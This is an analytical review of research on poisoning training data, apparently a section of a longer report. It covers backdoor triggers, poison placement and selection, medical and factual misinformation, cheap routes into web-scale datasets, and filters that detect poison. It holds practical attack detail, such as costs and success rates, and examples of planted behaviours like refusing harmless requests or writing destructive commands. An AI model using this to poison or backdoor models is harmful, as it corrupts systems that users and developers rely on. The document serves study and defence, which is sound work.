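The order of training examples can do some harm even if every example is clean. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that choosing which 75 examples a model sees first, without altering any, lowered its accuracy by 1.7% after one pass through the data. This untargeted damage was mild, since the model kept learning. Adding 200 poisoned examples could leave accuracy 10% lower after five passes, even though the training program shuffled them.

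### Many poisoned examples in one update

In the Pythia experiments, where the model learned to switch to German, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches came (every step, every second step or every fifth step). At a given share, the frequency of poisoned batches did not affect how many poisoned sequences the attack needed. A higher share increased that number, although the attack then took slightly fewer steps.

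This fits the researchers' suspicion that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. The updates apparently don't have to be adjacent, since four clean batches between them did not weaken the attack.

Packing had no simple effect on how fast the backdoor faded under clean training. One of three mixtures lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues make no claim about the cause. In a related test, clean training made the backdoor more precise. The poisoned model had sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. Early poison may therefore be weaker by the end of training but harder to notice.

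Batch size may determine whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 or 200 clean examples and two to five carefully chosen poisoned ones. When each update used the whole dataset, the attacks succeeded 72% to 92% of the time, but doubling the clean data reduced the success rate to zero. With batches of 32, the attacks still partly worked after the clean data was doubled, with success rates as high as 71% in individual runs.

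A likely reason is that batch size determines whether adding clean data dilutes a poisoned example's influence. If every update averages over all *N* examples, each pass produces one update, in which a poisoned example has a weight of 1/*N*, so doubling the data halves its influence per pass. With batches of 32, a poisoned example has a weight of 1/32 in the one update per pass that includes it, however many clean examples there are. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs all used small batches, which would help to explain why the number of poisoned examples mattered so much in them.

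### Examples near a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs to which it gives different labels. Clean examples are often sparse near the boundary, so a few poisoned ones can move it. Suppose a program labels an apple "small" or "large" by a majority vote of the training examples within 5 grams of its weight. If 50 clean examples lie that close to a typical small apple, an attacker has to add 51 mislabeled ones to change its label. For an in-between apple with only three such neighbors, four are enough. The training set is the same size in both cases, but each poisoned example makes up a much larger share of the vote where clean examples are sparse.

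In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in neural-network image classifiers, which don't vote in this way. They estimate that a mislabeled example near the boundary shifts the parameters about ten times as far as one from the middle of a class. Five to ten such examples made it more than 95% likely that the model would assign the attacker's label to inputs in the gap. Their backdoor usually succeeded more than 90% of the time when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, or about five of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

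These results don't isolate the effect of placement, because the attack also uses a trigger designed to push any image into the gap. The older attacks in the comparison mostly used simpler triggers. The attack was also easier to notice on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 images in 200 classes, where ordinary accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points in the convolutional networks. That is a surprisingly large drop for about ten poisoned images.

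With ordinary triggers, sparse regions may be a poor choice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, divided the candidate images into as many groups of similar images as there were poisoned examples to place, then poisoned the most typical image in each group. With a small patch as the trigger, this did much better than choosing at random:

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned | Random choice | One per group |
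|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20 (0.04%) | 81% | 98% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 150 (0.15%) | 84% | 94% |
| Imagenette | about 9,500 | 23 (0.25%) | 68% | 96% |

A variant designed to keep every image close to a poisoned one reached only about 51% on CIFAR-10, and it may use some of its few examples on outliers. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues. Their trigger moves every image into the same sparse region, so poisoned examples there resemble the inputs the attacker will use later. A plain patch leaves an image roughly where it was, so the poisoned examples have to represent the whole range of ordinary images.

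### Aiming at one subgroup

An attacker can also target only one kind of input. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues sorted training data into about 100 clusters of similar examples and added mislabeled members of one cluster. In a set of 7,000 face photographs, 29 poisoned examples (0.4%) raised a gender classifier's error on one cluster by 50 percentage points.

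The local share predicts this damage far better than the overall share. Using 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues report results for the five worst-affected clusters, which had about 180 clean members each. Adding poison equal to half the clean members, a local share of 33%, raised the error on these clusters by an average of 29 points. A local share of 50% raised it by 62 points, and a share of 67% raised it hardly any further. At 50%, the poison made up less than 1% of the whole dataset, and accuracy on other images fell by only 1.3 points.

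Those are the worst cases, and many clusters were much harder to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports a similarly wide spread in vulnerability on a dataset about people's incomes, using stronger attacks. The damage also depends on how much of the model is trained. On 12,500 film reviews, adding as many poisoned examples as a cluster had clean ones raised the error on the five worst clusters by 3 points when training adjusted only the last layers of a language model, and by 13 points when it adjusted all the layers.

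Concentration also helps an attacker who wants to change the answers to particular inputs. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, an existing attack on 30 chosen images succeeded for 13% of them when they came from one cluster and 7% when they were chosen at random from one class. Images in a cluster resemble one another, so poison that affects one is likely to affect others.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit for learners that decide each subgroup separately, much like the learner with many coins. If a dataset of *N* examples has *k* subgroups, an attacker needs at most *N*/*k* poisoned examples to make the model more likely than not to change. With 100 subgroups, that limit is 70 examples in a set of 7,000 and seven in a set of 700, or 1% of either.

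### Choosing a set that works together

In experiments on language models, Muhamed and colleagues varied only which requests they poisoned, keeping the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. To find effective sets of requests to poison, they trained a small model to predict how well a set would work, used it to rank hundreds of thousands of candidates, and tested the most promising.

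Choosing the best individual examples did not produce the best set. In one search that added examples one at a time, the success rate was 0% with two, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best on their own reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best one had no effect. The examples in effective sets tended to cover different topics, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results on images.

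Experiments that choose poisoned examples at random may therefore overstate how many a careful attacker needs. Muhamed and colleagues achieved an 80% success rate with nine chosen examples among 900 clean ones, whereas under Souly and colleagues' fitted formula, an attacker needs about 30 to reach that rate in a set of 1,000. However, Muhamed and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the data instead of one and planted a different behavior, so careful choice accounts for only part of the gap.

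### Whether placement matters more when data are scarce

For training order, Souly and colleagues did vary position and dataset size together. For the choice of inputs, there seems to be no published experiment that varies both while holding everything else fixed. The closest is the comparison by Muhamed and colleagues of smaller and larger fine-tuning sets:

| Planted behavior | Clean examples | Poisoned | Random choice | Careful choice |
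|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 200 | 4 | 4% | 72% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 900 | 9 | 20% | 80% |
| Writing a destructive command | 100 | 5 | 39% | 92% |
| Writing a destructive command | 900 | 9 | 29% | 69% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 100 | 2 | 28% | 67% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | about 1,000 | 5 | 34% | 58% |

Careful choice added an average of 53 percentage points in the small sets and 41 in the large ones. This difference may not be due to data scarcity, because the large sets also had more poisoned examples and twice as many passes, and the search used 1,500 trial runs at the small size but only about ten at the large size. The test that doubled the clean data doesn't show whether careful choice helps more when data are scarce, because it included no randomly chosen sets for comparison.

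The image results show no clear link between dataset size and the gain from Yang and colleagues' method. With the patch trigger, the method gained most on Imagenette, the smallest dataset. With another trigger, which blends a faint pattern into the whole image, it gained about 9 points on both Imagenette and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 has five times as many images.

Theory doesn't clearly show that careful placement helps an attacker more when the dataset is small. In the approximation that Feng and colleagues use, the shift that a poisoned example causes is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, whether the example lies near the boundary or far from it. Shrinking the dataset would therefore strengthen both kinds of example by the same factor. In the apple example, careful placement loses some of its advantage because an attacker must plant at least one example. With a tenth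 of the data, the attacker would need six mislabeled examples among the typical apples or one in the gap, instead of 51 or four, so the difference falls from 47 examples to five.

A small dataset makes the search for a good set cheaper. One trial run took Muhamed and colleagues about three minutes on the small dataset and 40 on the large one, and they estimated that a full search would cost roughly $75 to $150. But the attacker still has to imitate the developer's model and data. When the researchers tried their chosen sets on nine other models, the sets beat randomly chosen ones on six models for two of the behaviors and on only four models for the third.

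## Specialized subjects with few clean documents

Clean documents often contradict a false claim about a real subject, whereas they never contain a made-up trigger phrase. If an attacker plants pages that give the wrong dose for a medicine, the training set probably also contains pages with the right dose, and the model learns from both. This attack needs no trigger, since anyone who asks about the medicine may get the false answer.

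Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents has 500 that describe a rare disease correctly, and an attacker adds 250 that describe it falsely. The false documents are only 0.00025% of the corpus but a third of the documents about the disease. The table shows how both shares change with the amount of clean data if the attacker always adds 250 documents.

| Corpus | True documents on the disease | Share of the corpus | Local share |
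|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million documents | 500 | 0.00025% | 33% |
| 1 billion, with ten times as much on every subject | 5,000 | 0.000025% | 5% |
| 1 billion, with nothing new on the disease | 500 | 0.000025% | 33% |
| 100 million, with fewer documents on the disease | 50 | 0.00025% | 83% |

If only the number of false documents mattered, the attack would work equally well in all four cases. If their share of the corpus mattered, both larger corpora would be harder to poison. If the local share mattered, the third corpus would be as easy to poison as the first, while the second would be much harder and the fourth much easier. Learning theory suggests that the local share matters, since in the example with many coins, the attacker succeeds by controlling the evidence on one coin.

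### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues poisoned The Pile, a public training set that includes medical papers. They used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. According to the news site Futurism, harmful content rose by 4.8% when they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles. TechSpot, another news site, reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. The 4.8% increase is the better measure of the damage because some of the incorrect answers would probably have been wrong without any poison.

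The misinformation also made models produce more harmful content on medical subjects it did not cover. NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models still failed to reveal which models were poisoned.

The figure of 0.001% makes the attack look smaller than it was, because most of The Pile has nothing to do with vaccines. If 0.01% of the clean tokens concerned vaccines, for example, misinformation would have made up about 9% of the vaccine text. The researchers gradually lowered the percentage of misinformation to look for a harmless level, so the number of false articles, their share of all the data and their share of the vaccine text all fell together.

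The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The article and token counts are both 20 times those in the original attack, so the estimate assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the training data. That would be right under a local-share rule if the larger corpus also had 20 times as much clean text on vaccines. Under a count rule, the original 2,000 articles would be enough.

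Fine-tuning studies use much higher shares of poisoned data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), Yang, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write a normal answer and a harmful one for each of 1,000 summarized notes on hospital patients. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans. They then fine-tuned several models with different percentages of harmful answers. The models gave more bad advice as the percentage rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect leveled off only at around 75%.

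The published version, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), adds newer models and finds the same pattern. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, GPT-4o recommended a vaccine to 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% after fine-tuning on normal answers. It recommended the dangerous drug combination to 60% of patients, compared with 0.5%. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 79% after fine-tuning on the harmful vaccine answers and 82% after clean training, so an ordinary test would hardly have raised suspicion.

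The number of training notes never changed and the notes all came with the same few questions, so the poisoned count, the poisoned share and the local share rose together. Yang and colleagues conclude that complex medical tasks take a higher concentration of poison than general ones. Another possible reason for the higher concentration is that their clean examples contradict the poisoned ones by giving the opposite answer to the same question about similar patients. About 30 poisoned examples in 1,000 were enough for Souly and colleagues to make Llama comply with harmful requests, but a trigger marked the requests it should comply with.

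### False facts beside true ones

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measured how the local share affects a model's answers. It used continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model by training it on new text. The new text consisted entirely of statements about 52 subjects, such as the fastest animal or the atomic number of gold. Each subject had a true answer and a plausible false one (cheetah or tiger, 79 or 78), and the statements were written in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. Because the text contained nothing else, its poisoned share and its local share were the same.

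The tests covered four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 30% of the answers matched neither version. The last column of the table leaves out these answers, using 30% throughout as an approximation.

| False statements in the new text | Answers that were false | Share of the clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% | 7% to 13% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% | 39% to 47% |
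| 90% or 100% | 55% to 64% | 79% to 91% |

The rate of false answers followed the local share of false statements fairly closely. The models' preferences tended to stay the same for long periods and then switch quickly, although the effect looks gradual on average. When all the statements were false, a visible shift began after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

Churina and colleagues kept the length of training fixed, so every additional false statement replaced a true one. False answers could therefore have become more common because the model saw more false statements or because it saw fewer true ones.

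The local share of false statements in the most recent training seems to matter more than their local share across all of a model's training. The models' original training presumably included thousands of statements that Paris is the capital of France. If those counted fully, the local share of the false statements would have been tiny and the new text should have had little effect. The result resembles the fine-tuning runs in which clean examples at the end of training erased an earlier backdoor.

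Surprisingly, common facts shifted more than specialized ones, the opposite of what we would expect if earlier documents protected a fact. The reason is unclear, but the result is a reason not to assume that obscure facts are easier to change in a model. However, the new text in this experiment contained as many true statements of obscure facts as of common ones, which would rarely happen in a real corpus.

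Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, kept the number of true statements fixed. Their training set had 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of these countries they added 500 or 1,000 false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then checked which of the two cities the model considered more likely. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters gave the same result:

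| False statements per country | True statements per country | Local share | Share of all statements | False capital preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 52% | 22% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 465 | 68% | 35% | 100% |

This looks like a majority vote, with a near tie at 52% and a clear winner at 68%. The strength of the smaller model's preferences supports this reading. After training on true statements only, it favored the true capital by odds of more than ten million to one per token. After 500 false statements, the average odds were about 1.2 to 1 for the true capital where the model still preferred it, and 1.35 to 1 for the false one where it had switched. These odds are close to the ratio of false to true statements, which was 1.08 to 1.

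Because the number of true statements stayed fixed, the poisoned count and the local share still rose together. The numbers also depend on the model and the training recipe. In single runs with another recipe, 128 false statements per fact were enough to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B always prefer the false capital.

### Using a false fact

A model that favors the false capital in a direct comparison may still rarely give answers that lead to it in another task. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. After training on 1,000 false statements, the smaller model's answers led to the false capital in 21.3% of games, compared with 6.9% after the same amount of truthful training. For the larger model, the figures were 5.6%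 and 1.6%.

Doubling the false statements from 500 to 1,000 raised the direct preference from 54.5% to 100%, but raised the smaller model's rate in the game only from 17.7% to 21.3%. The sharp change around a local share of one half may therefore come partly from asking a question with only two possible answers, where a rise in the false answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as a complete reversal.

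In two additional runs, Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements about the 11 countries and kept the 1,000 false ones. This raised the local share from 68% to 100% without changing the poisoned count. The researchers measured how many games switched from the true capital to the false one, beyond the usual disagreement between two clean models:

| Model | True statements kept | True statements removed |
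|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Under a local-share rule, there should have been more switches without the true statements, but there were fewer. The evidence is weak because each figure in the last column comes from a single run, and the runs with true statements varied by several percentage points. Without the true statements, the models also picked other wrong cities many times, so the removal may have made their answers more erratic instead of strengthening the false claim. The direct comparison can't settle this because it had already reached 100% and couldn't rise further.

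Experiments with further training give clearer evidence that clean documents help only if they concern the right subject. Tian and Rizoiu further trained poisoned models on true geography statements that left out the affected countries. Afterward, the models preferred the true capital in only 14 of 165 comparisons. After the same amount of training on true statements about the affected countries, they preferred it in 163. The large supply of unrelated clean text had almost no effect. This is hard to explain if the poison's effect depends on its share of all the data. However, the models saw the clean statements after the poison, and mixing the two could have a different effect.

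### Claims that clean text rarely contradicts

Many false or slanted claims are about narrow subjects. For example, thousands of web pages mention both Citroën and Renault, but few discuss which is better on rough roads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested claims of this kind about three pairs of companies, including Boeing and Airbus. Its poisoned examples repeated 40 short questions and answers that favored one company in the pair.

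The experiments used five model sizes, and each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Some pairs of runs therefore had nearly the same number of poisoned tokens but differed about tenfold in the total amount of text. The table shows how many percentage points the preference for the attacker's company rose in each pair:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 9.5 (65 million parameters, 0.01% poison) | 11.1 (709 million, 0.001%) |
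| About 560,000 | 16.0 (150 million, 0.01%) | 11.2 (1.3 billion, 0.001%) |
| About 2.7 million | 18.6 (65 million, 0.1%) | 17.6 (709 million, 0.01%) |
| About 5.6 million | 20.1 (150 million, 0.1%) | 18.7 (1.3 billion, 0.01%) |

In three of the four pairs, the effect was nearly the same even though the poisoned share was ten times as high in the smaller model. When the share stayed at 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the result better than their share does.

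As in the gibberish experiments, model size changed along with the amount of text, which may have hidden some dilution. But if dilution was small, the result fits the idea that clean text matters only when it contradicts the poison. The larger corpora surely contained more pages about Renault, but few of them would have contradicted the claim that Citroën is better on rough roads. The poison's local share fell among pages that mention the companies, but it may have stayed close to 100% among pages that compare them on that point.

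Tian and Rizoiu found a similar distinction in a real case. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, only 24 of them for deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu put 100 short passages from the false posts into 256,000 tokens of training text for a small Qwen model, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

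Only seven of those 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so the model had learned the story more firmly than the figure. In a further experiment, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately:

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58% | 0% |
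| 183 | Charged | 0% | 42% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 67% | 42% |

A document can therefore be accurate on one point and poisoned on another. A page with the correct number adds clean evidence about the number, but it may do nothing to counter the story of mass arson arrests. Someone estimating the local share would need to count only the pages that support or contradict the particular claim, rather than all pages about the bushfires.

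The bushfire experiment provides little evidence about how many false passages the attack needs. In one run with 25 false passages instead of 100, 6 of the model's 12 answers stated that arrests had been made, compared with 5 of 12 in the matching run with 100. Twenty-five passages may have been enough, but a single run can't establish that.

### Languages and dialects with little text

Clean documents are also scarce in languages with few speakers online. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in such a language, but its experiments don't test this. No published experiment seems to have planted the same false claim in a large and a small language and compared the results.

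The local share of poisoned documents within one language could overstate the danger, because models carry some knowledge from one language to another. If a model has read the correct dose of a medicine in thousands of English pages, those pages may also help counteract 50 false pages in Icelandic. But this protection is unlikely to be complete, since Churina and colleagues found that false facts transfer only imperfectly between languages, and the same may be true of correct ones. Local news, small-town politics and regional law may also not appear in English at all.

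The closest evidence concerns a dialect. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instructions plus prompts in African American Vernacular English, which they paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. They then used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the models' answers to new prompts in the dialect. With 200 poisoned examples, the scores were:

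| Clean examples | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| 15,000 | 66.1 | 2.4 |

With more clean data, the smaller model was much more toxic, while the larger one showed almost no toxicity. The larger model scored 2.4, below the 5.3 it scored without any poison. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the irregular pattern may reflect complex interactions, but they give one score for each setting, so chance differences between training runs could also explain it.

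The experiment also doesn't test competition between true and false documents. All the added dialect examples were poisoned, so the dialect worked like a trigger and the local share was close to 100% in both sets. A count rule and a local-share rule would both predict similar results with 4,000 and 15,000 clean examples, but both models' results differed between the two. A test of how scarcity affects a dialect would need harmless examples in that dialect, such as ordinary questions with helpful answers.

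### False pages in live search

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat false claims from a page it was not trained on. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers from misleading online sources. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a problem of source selection, separate from false documents in training data.

A shortage of reliable pages on a subject could help an attacker mislead a chatbot through web search or through its training data, but in different ways. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat a false claim from a single page if that page ranks first, and the effect can disappear when the page is deleted. In training, the model has to learn the claim from its documents, and deleting the page later doesn't remove what the model has learned. So if someone plants a false page and a chatbot with web access repeats its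 claim, that doesn't show that a few documents can poison a model's training.

Correct information from search or the prompt can also hide the effects of poisoning. When Tian and Rizoiu included the correct legal categories in the prompt, the models they had trained on the bushfire posts no longer claimed in any of 12 answers that people had been arrested for arson. A test of what a model learned in training should therefore run with search off and no reference material in the prompt.

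### A mixture of count and local share

The earlier model with a single trigger weight also works for facts, with 0 for the true answer and 1 for the false one. The weight starts at 0. False documents pull it toward 1 as poisoned examples did before, and true documents pull it back toward 0 by the same fraction *r* of the remaining distance. If *m* false and *k* true documents arrive in random order, the average final weight is

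*w* = *ℓ* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^(*m* + *k*))

where *ℓ* is the local share, *m*/(*m* + *k*). For *r* = 0.02:

| False documents | True documents | Local share | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 250 | 0 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 250 | 500 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 5% | 0.05 |

When a subject has very few documents, true or false, the weight is roughly *r* × *m*, so the number of false documents matters most. Twenty true documents make little difference because the model has barely learned anything about the subject. When there are hundreds of documents, the weight is close to the local share, and true documents provide real protection. The rest of the corpus does not matter in either case.

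The evidence favors such a mixture over either rule alone, though not decisively. The near tie between 500 false and 465 true statements supports the local share, as does the fact that unrelated geography did not restore the true capitals. The company comparisons support the count where little clean text contradicts the claim. The illustration leaves out many other factors, including what a model infers from related subjects and when each document appears in training.

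If the mixture is right, an attacker who targets a sparse subject needs enough false documents both to compete with the true ones, which is easy when there are only five, and to teach the model the claim. The trivia tests on BLOOM suggest that ten documents are often too few to teach a model even a true fact, so ten false ones would probably often fail too, even with no true ones to compete with.

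The missing experiment would vary the number of false and true documents independently while keeping the model and the total amount of text fixed. It could use invented facts, such as the founding dates of imaginary villages, so the model wouldn't already know them. Each village would have 10, 50 or 250 false documents and 0, 50, 500 or 5,000 true ones. A single training run could cover every combination, because hundreds of villages fit into one corpus. Repeating the run with ten times as much unrelated text would test whether the share of the whole corpus matters. Under a local-share rule, 50 false documents against 500 true ones should work about as well as 500 against 5,000. Under a count rule, 250 false documents should work equally well against none and against 5,000.

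## Access, inspection and defense when data are few

The case for thinking that small datasets are easier to poison rests on four premises:

1. An attack on a small training set needs no more poisoned examples than an attack on a large one.
2. The attacker can get that many examples into the set.
3. Nobody will notice them.
4. Later training will not remove their effect.

An attack succeeds only if all four conditions hold. Small datasets are therefore easier targets only if access, concealment and persistence are also no harder to achieve in them than in large datasets.

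There is good evidence that a backdoor with a made-up trigger needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the training set. By the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama runs, shrinking a set from 100,000 examples to 1,000 lowers that number only from about 34 to 30, so almost any advantage of attacking a small set must come from something other than needing fewer poisoned examples. For other attacks, the amount of clean data can matter more, and in either direction. The number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German needed more poison when clean lists were scarce, while a false claim about a real subject probably needs less when few true documents contradict it.

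### Getting poisoned examples into the data

Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training set and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could make those changes. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 images made a model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

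Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots taken on a published schedule. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes, and roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. Ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit, they estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Wikipedias in other languages were more vulnerable, and multilingual training sets often rely on them more heavily, which is one reason to worry about languages with little text.

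The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since added checks that a downloaded image matches the original.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides newer evidence about ordinary web pages. It searched 181,857 crawled pages for comment sections, swapped poisoned comments into saved copies, and ran the copies through the tools that prepare Dolma 3, an open training set. Each percentage below is a share of what remained after the previous step.

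| Step | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which is feasible with automated software. Text in advertisements would almost never get in, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

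The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection would block some comments. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the gibberish documents used in the 250-document result. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test, this removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

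None of these routes reaches a fine-tuning set that a company writes itself or buys from a contractor. Nobody seems to have measured how often an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, so there is no figure to compare with the 0.13%. Some fine-tuning sets are more open to outsiders. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had collected prompts from its users for fine-tuning, and that academic projects had invited anyone to submit tasks.

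A small set can also keep an attacker from adding enough poisoned examples. Suppose one of many contributors writes 2% of the examples and needs to plant 30. In a set of 1,000, this person writes only 20 examples, too few even if all are poisoned. In a set of 10,000, the same person writes 200 and can mix 30 poisoned examples with 170 clean ones. Small sets are therefore easier to poison mainly for someone who supplies a large part of them, such as a sole contractor.

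### Finding poison by reading

At 30 seconds per example, one person can read 1,000 examples in a little over eight hours. Reading 100,000 would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. Most teams with a set that large would check a sample or use an automatic filter.

Suppose a dataset contains 50 poisoned examples and someone reads 100 examples chosen at random. If the dataset has 1,000 examples, the chance that all 100 are clean is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the reader sees at least one poisoned example more than 99% of the time. If it has 100,000 examples, the chance that all 100 are clean is about 0.9995^100, or 95%, so the reader sees at least one only about 5% of the time.

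More generally, if someone reads a fraction *f* of a set with *m* poisoned examples, the chance of meeting at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

The size of the set doesn't appear in this formula. For a given number of poisoned examples, the reader has to cover the same fraction of any set, which means far more reading in a large one. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one:

| Poisoned examples | Fraction to read | In a set of 1,000 | In a set of 100,000 |
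|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 258 | 25,900 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 94 | 9,500 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 57 | 5,800 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 11 | 1,200 |

If an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, inspection gives the defender of a small dataset a strong advantage. Finding one poisoned example is often enough, because the person inspecting the data can then search the rest for the same odd phrase.

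But this calculation assumes that readers recognize poisoned examples. That is reasonable for a harmful request that contains three nonsense words and gets a helpful answer, but less so for a wrong drug dose, which a reader without medical training would miss. If only 10 of 50 poisoned examples look suspicious, the reader has to read 258 examples in the small set instead of 57.

A reader would notice almost nothing wrong with other poisoned data. Wan and colleagues' correctly labeled examples were real opinions, chosen because they mentioned James Bond often and were only mildly positive. The number lists contained no German. A trial run on the suspicious part of the data may not reveal such poison either, since it sometimes takes effect only after the developer adds clean examples.

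### Filters that look for poison

Automatic filters often use the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a training example. Wan and colleagues trained a model for two passes on about 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned with false labels, and then discarded the 6.3% with the highest loss. This removed half of the poisoned examples and about 265 clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 92.8% without the filter, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3%.

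The filter's effectiveness depended heavily on when it was applied. After six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and catching half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. Someone with few examples can hardly give up that much.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that poisoned examples are the easiest to learn. Its method, HARVEY, needs no data known to be clean. It trains a model on all the data and selects the half of the examples with the lowest loss. A new model then learns from that half and unlearns the rest, and the process repeats until the model has learned the backdoor and little else. Images that this model still predicts well are probably poisoned, so the developer discards most of them and trains a final model on the remaining data. A further step recovers clean images that the process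 wrongly flagged. The attack success rate fell below 2% even in the worst case.

The two filters discard opposite ends of the data, and the amount of poison probably explains why both can work. In most of their tests, Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the images, or 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A pattern that recurs 5,000 times is easy to learn, while 100 false labels spread over several tasks take longer to learn. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned, if any, therefore doesn't know which end to discard. HARVEY's results are also weak evidence about an attack with 30 poisoned examples.

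Even a classifier trained on known examples of the poison can do badly. In *Phantom Transfer*, a classifier sorting text into clean data and four kinds of poison was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### Training the poison away

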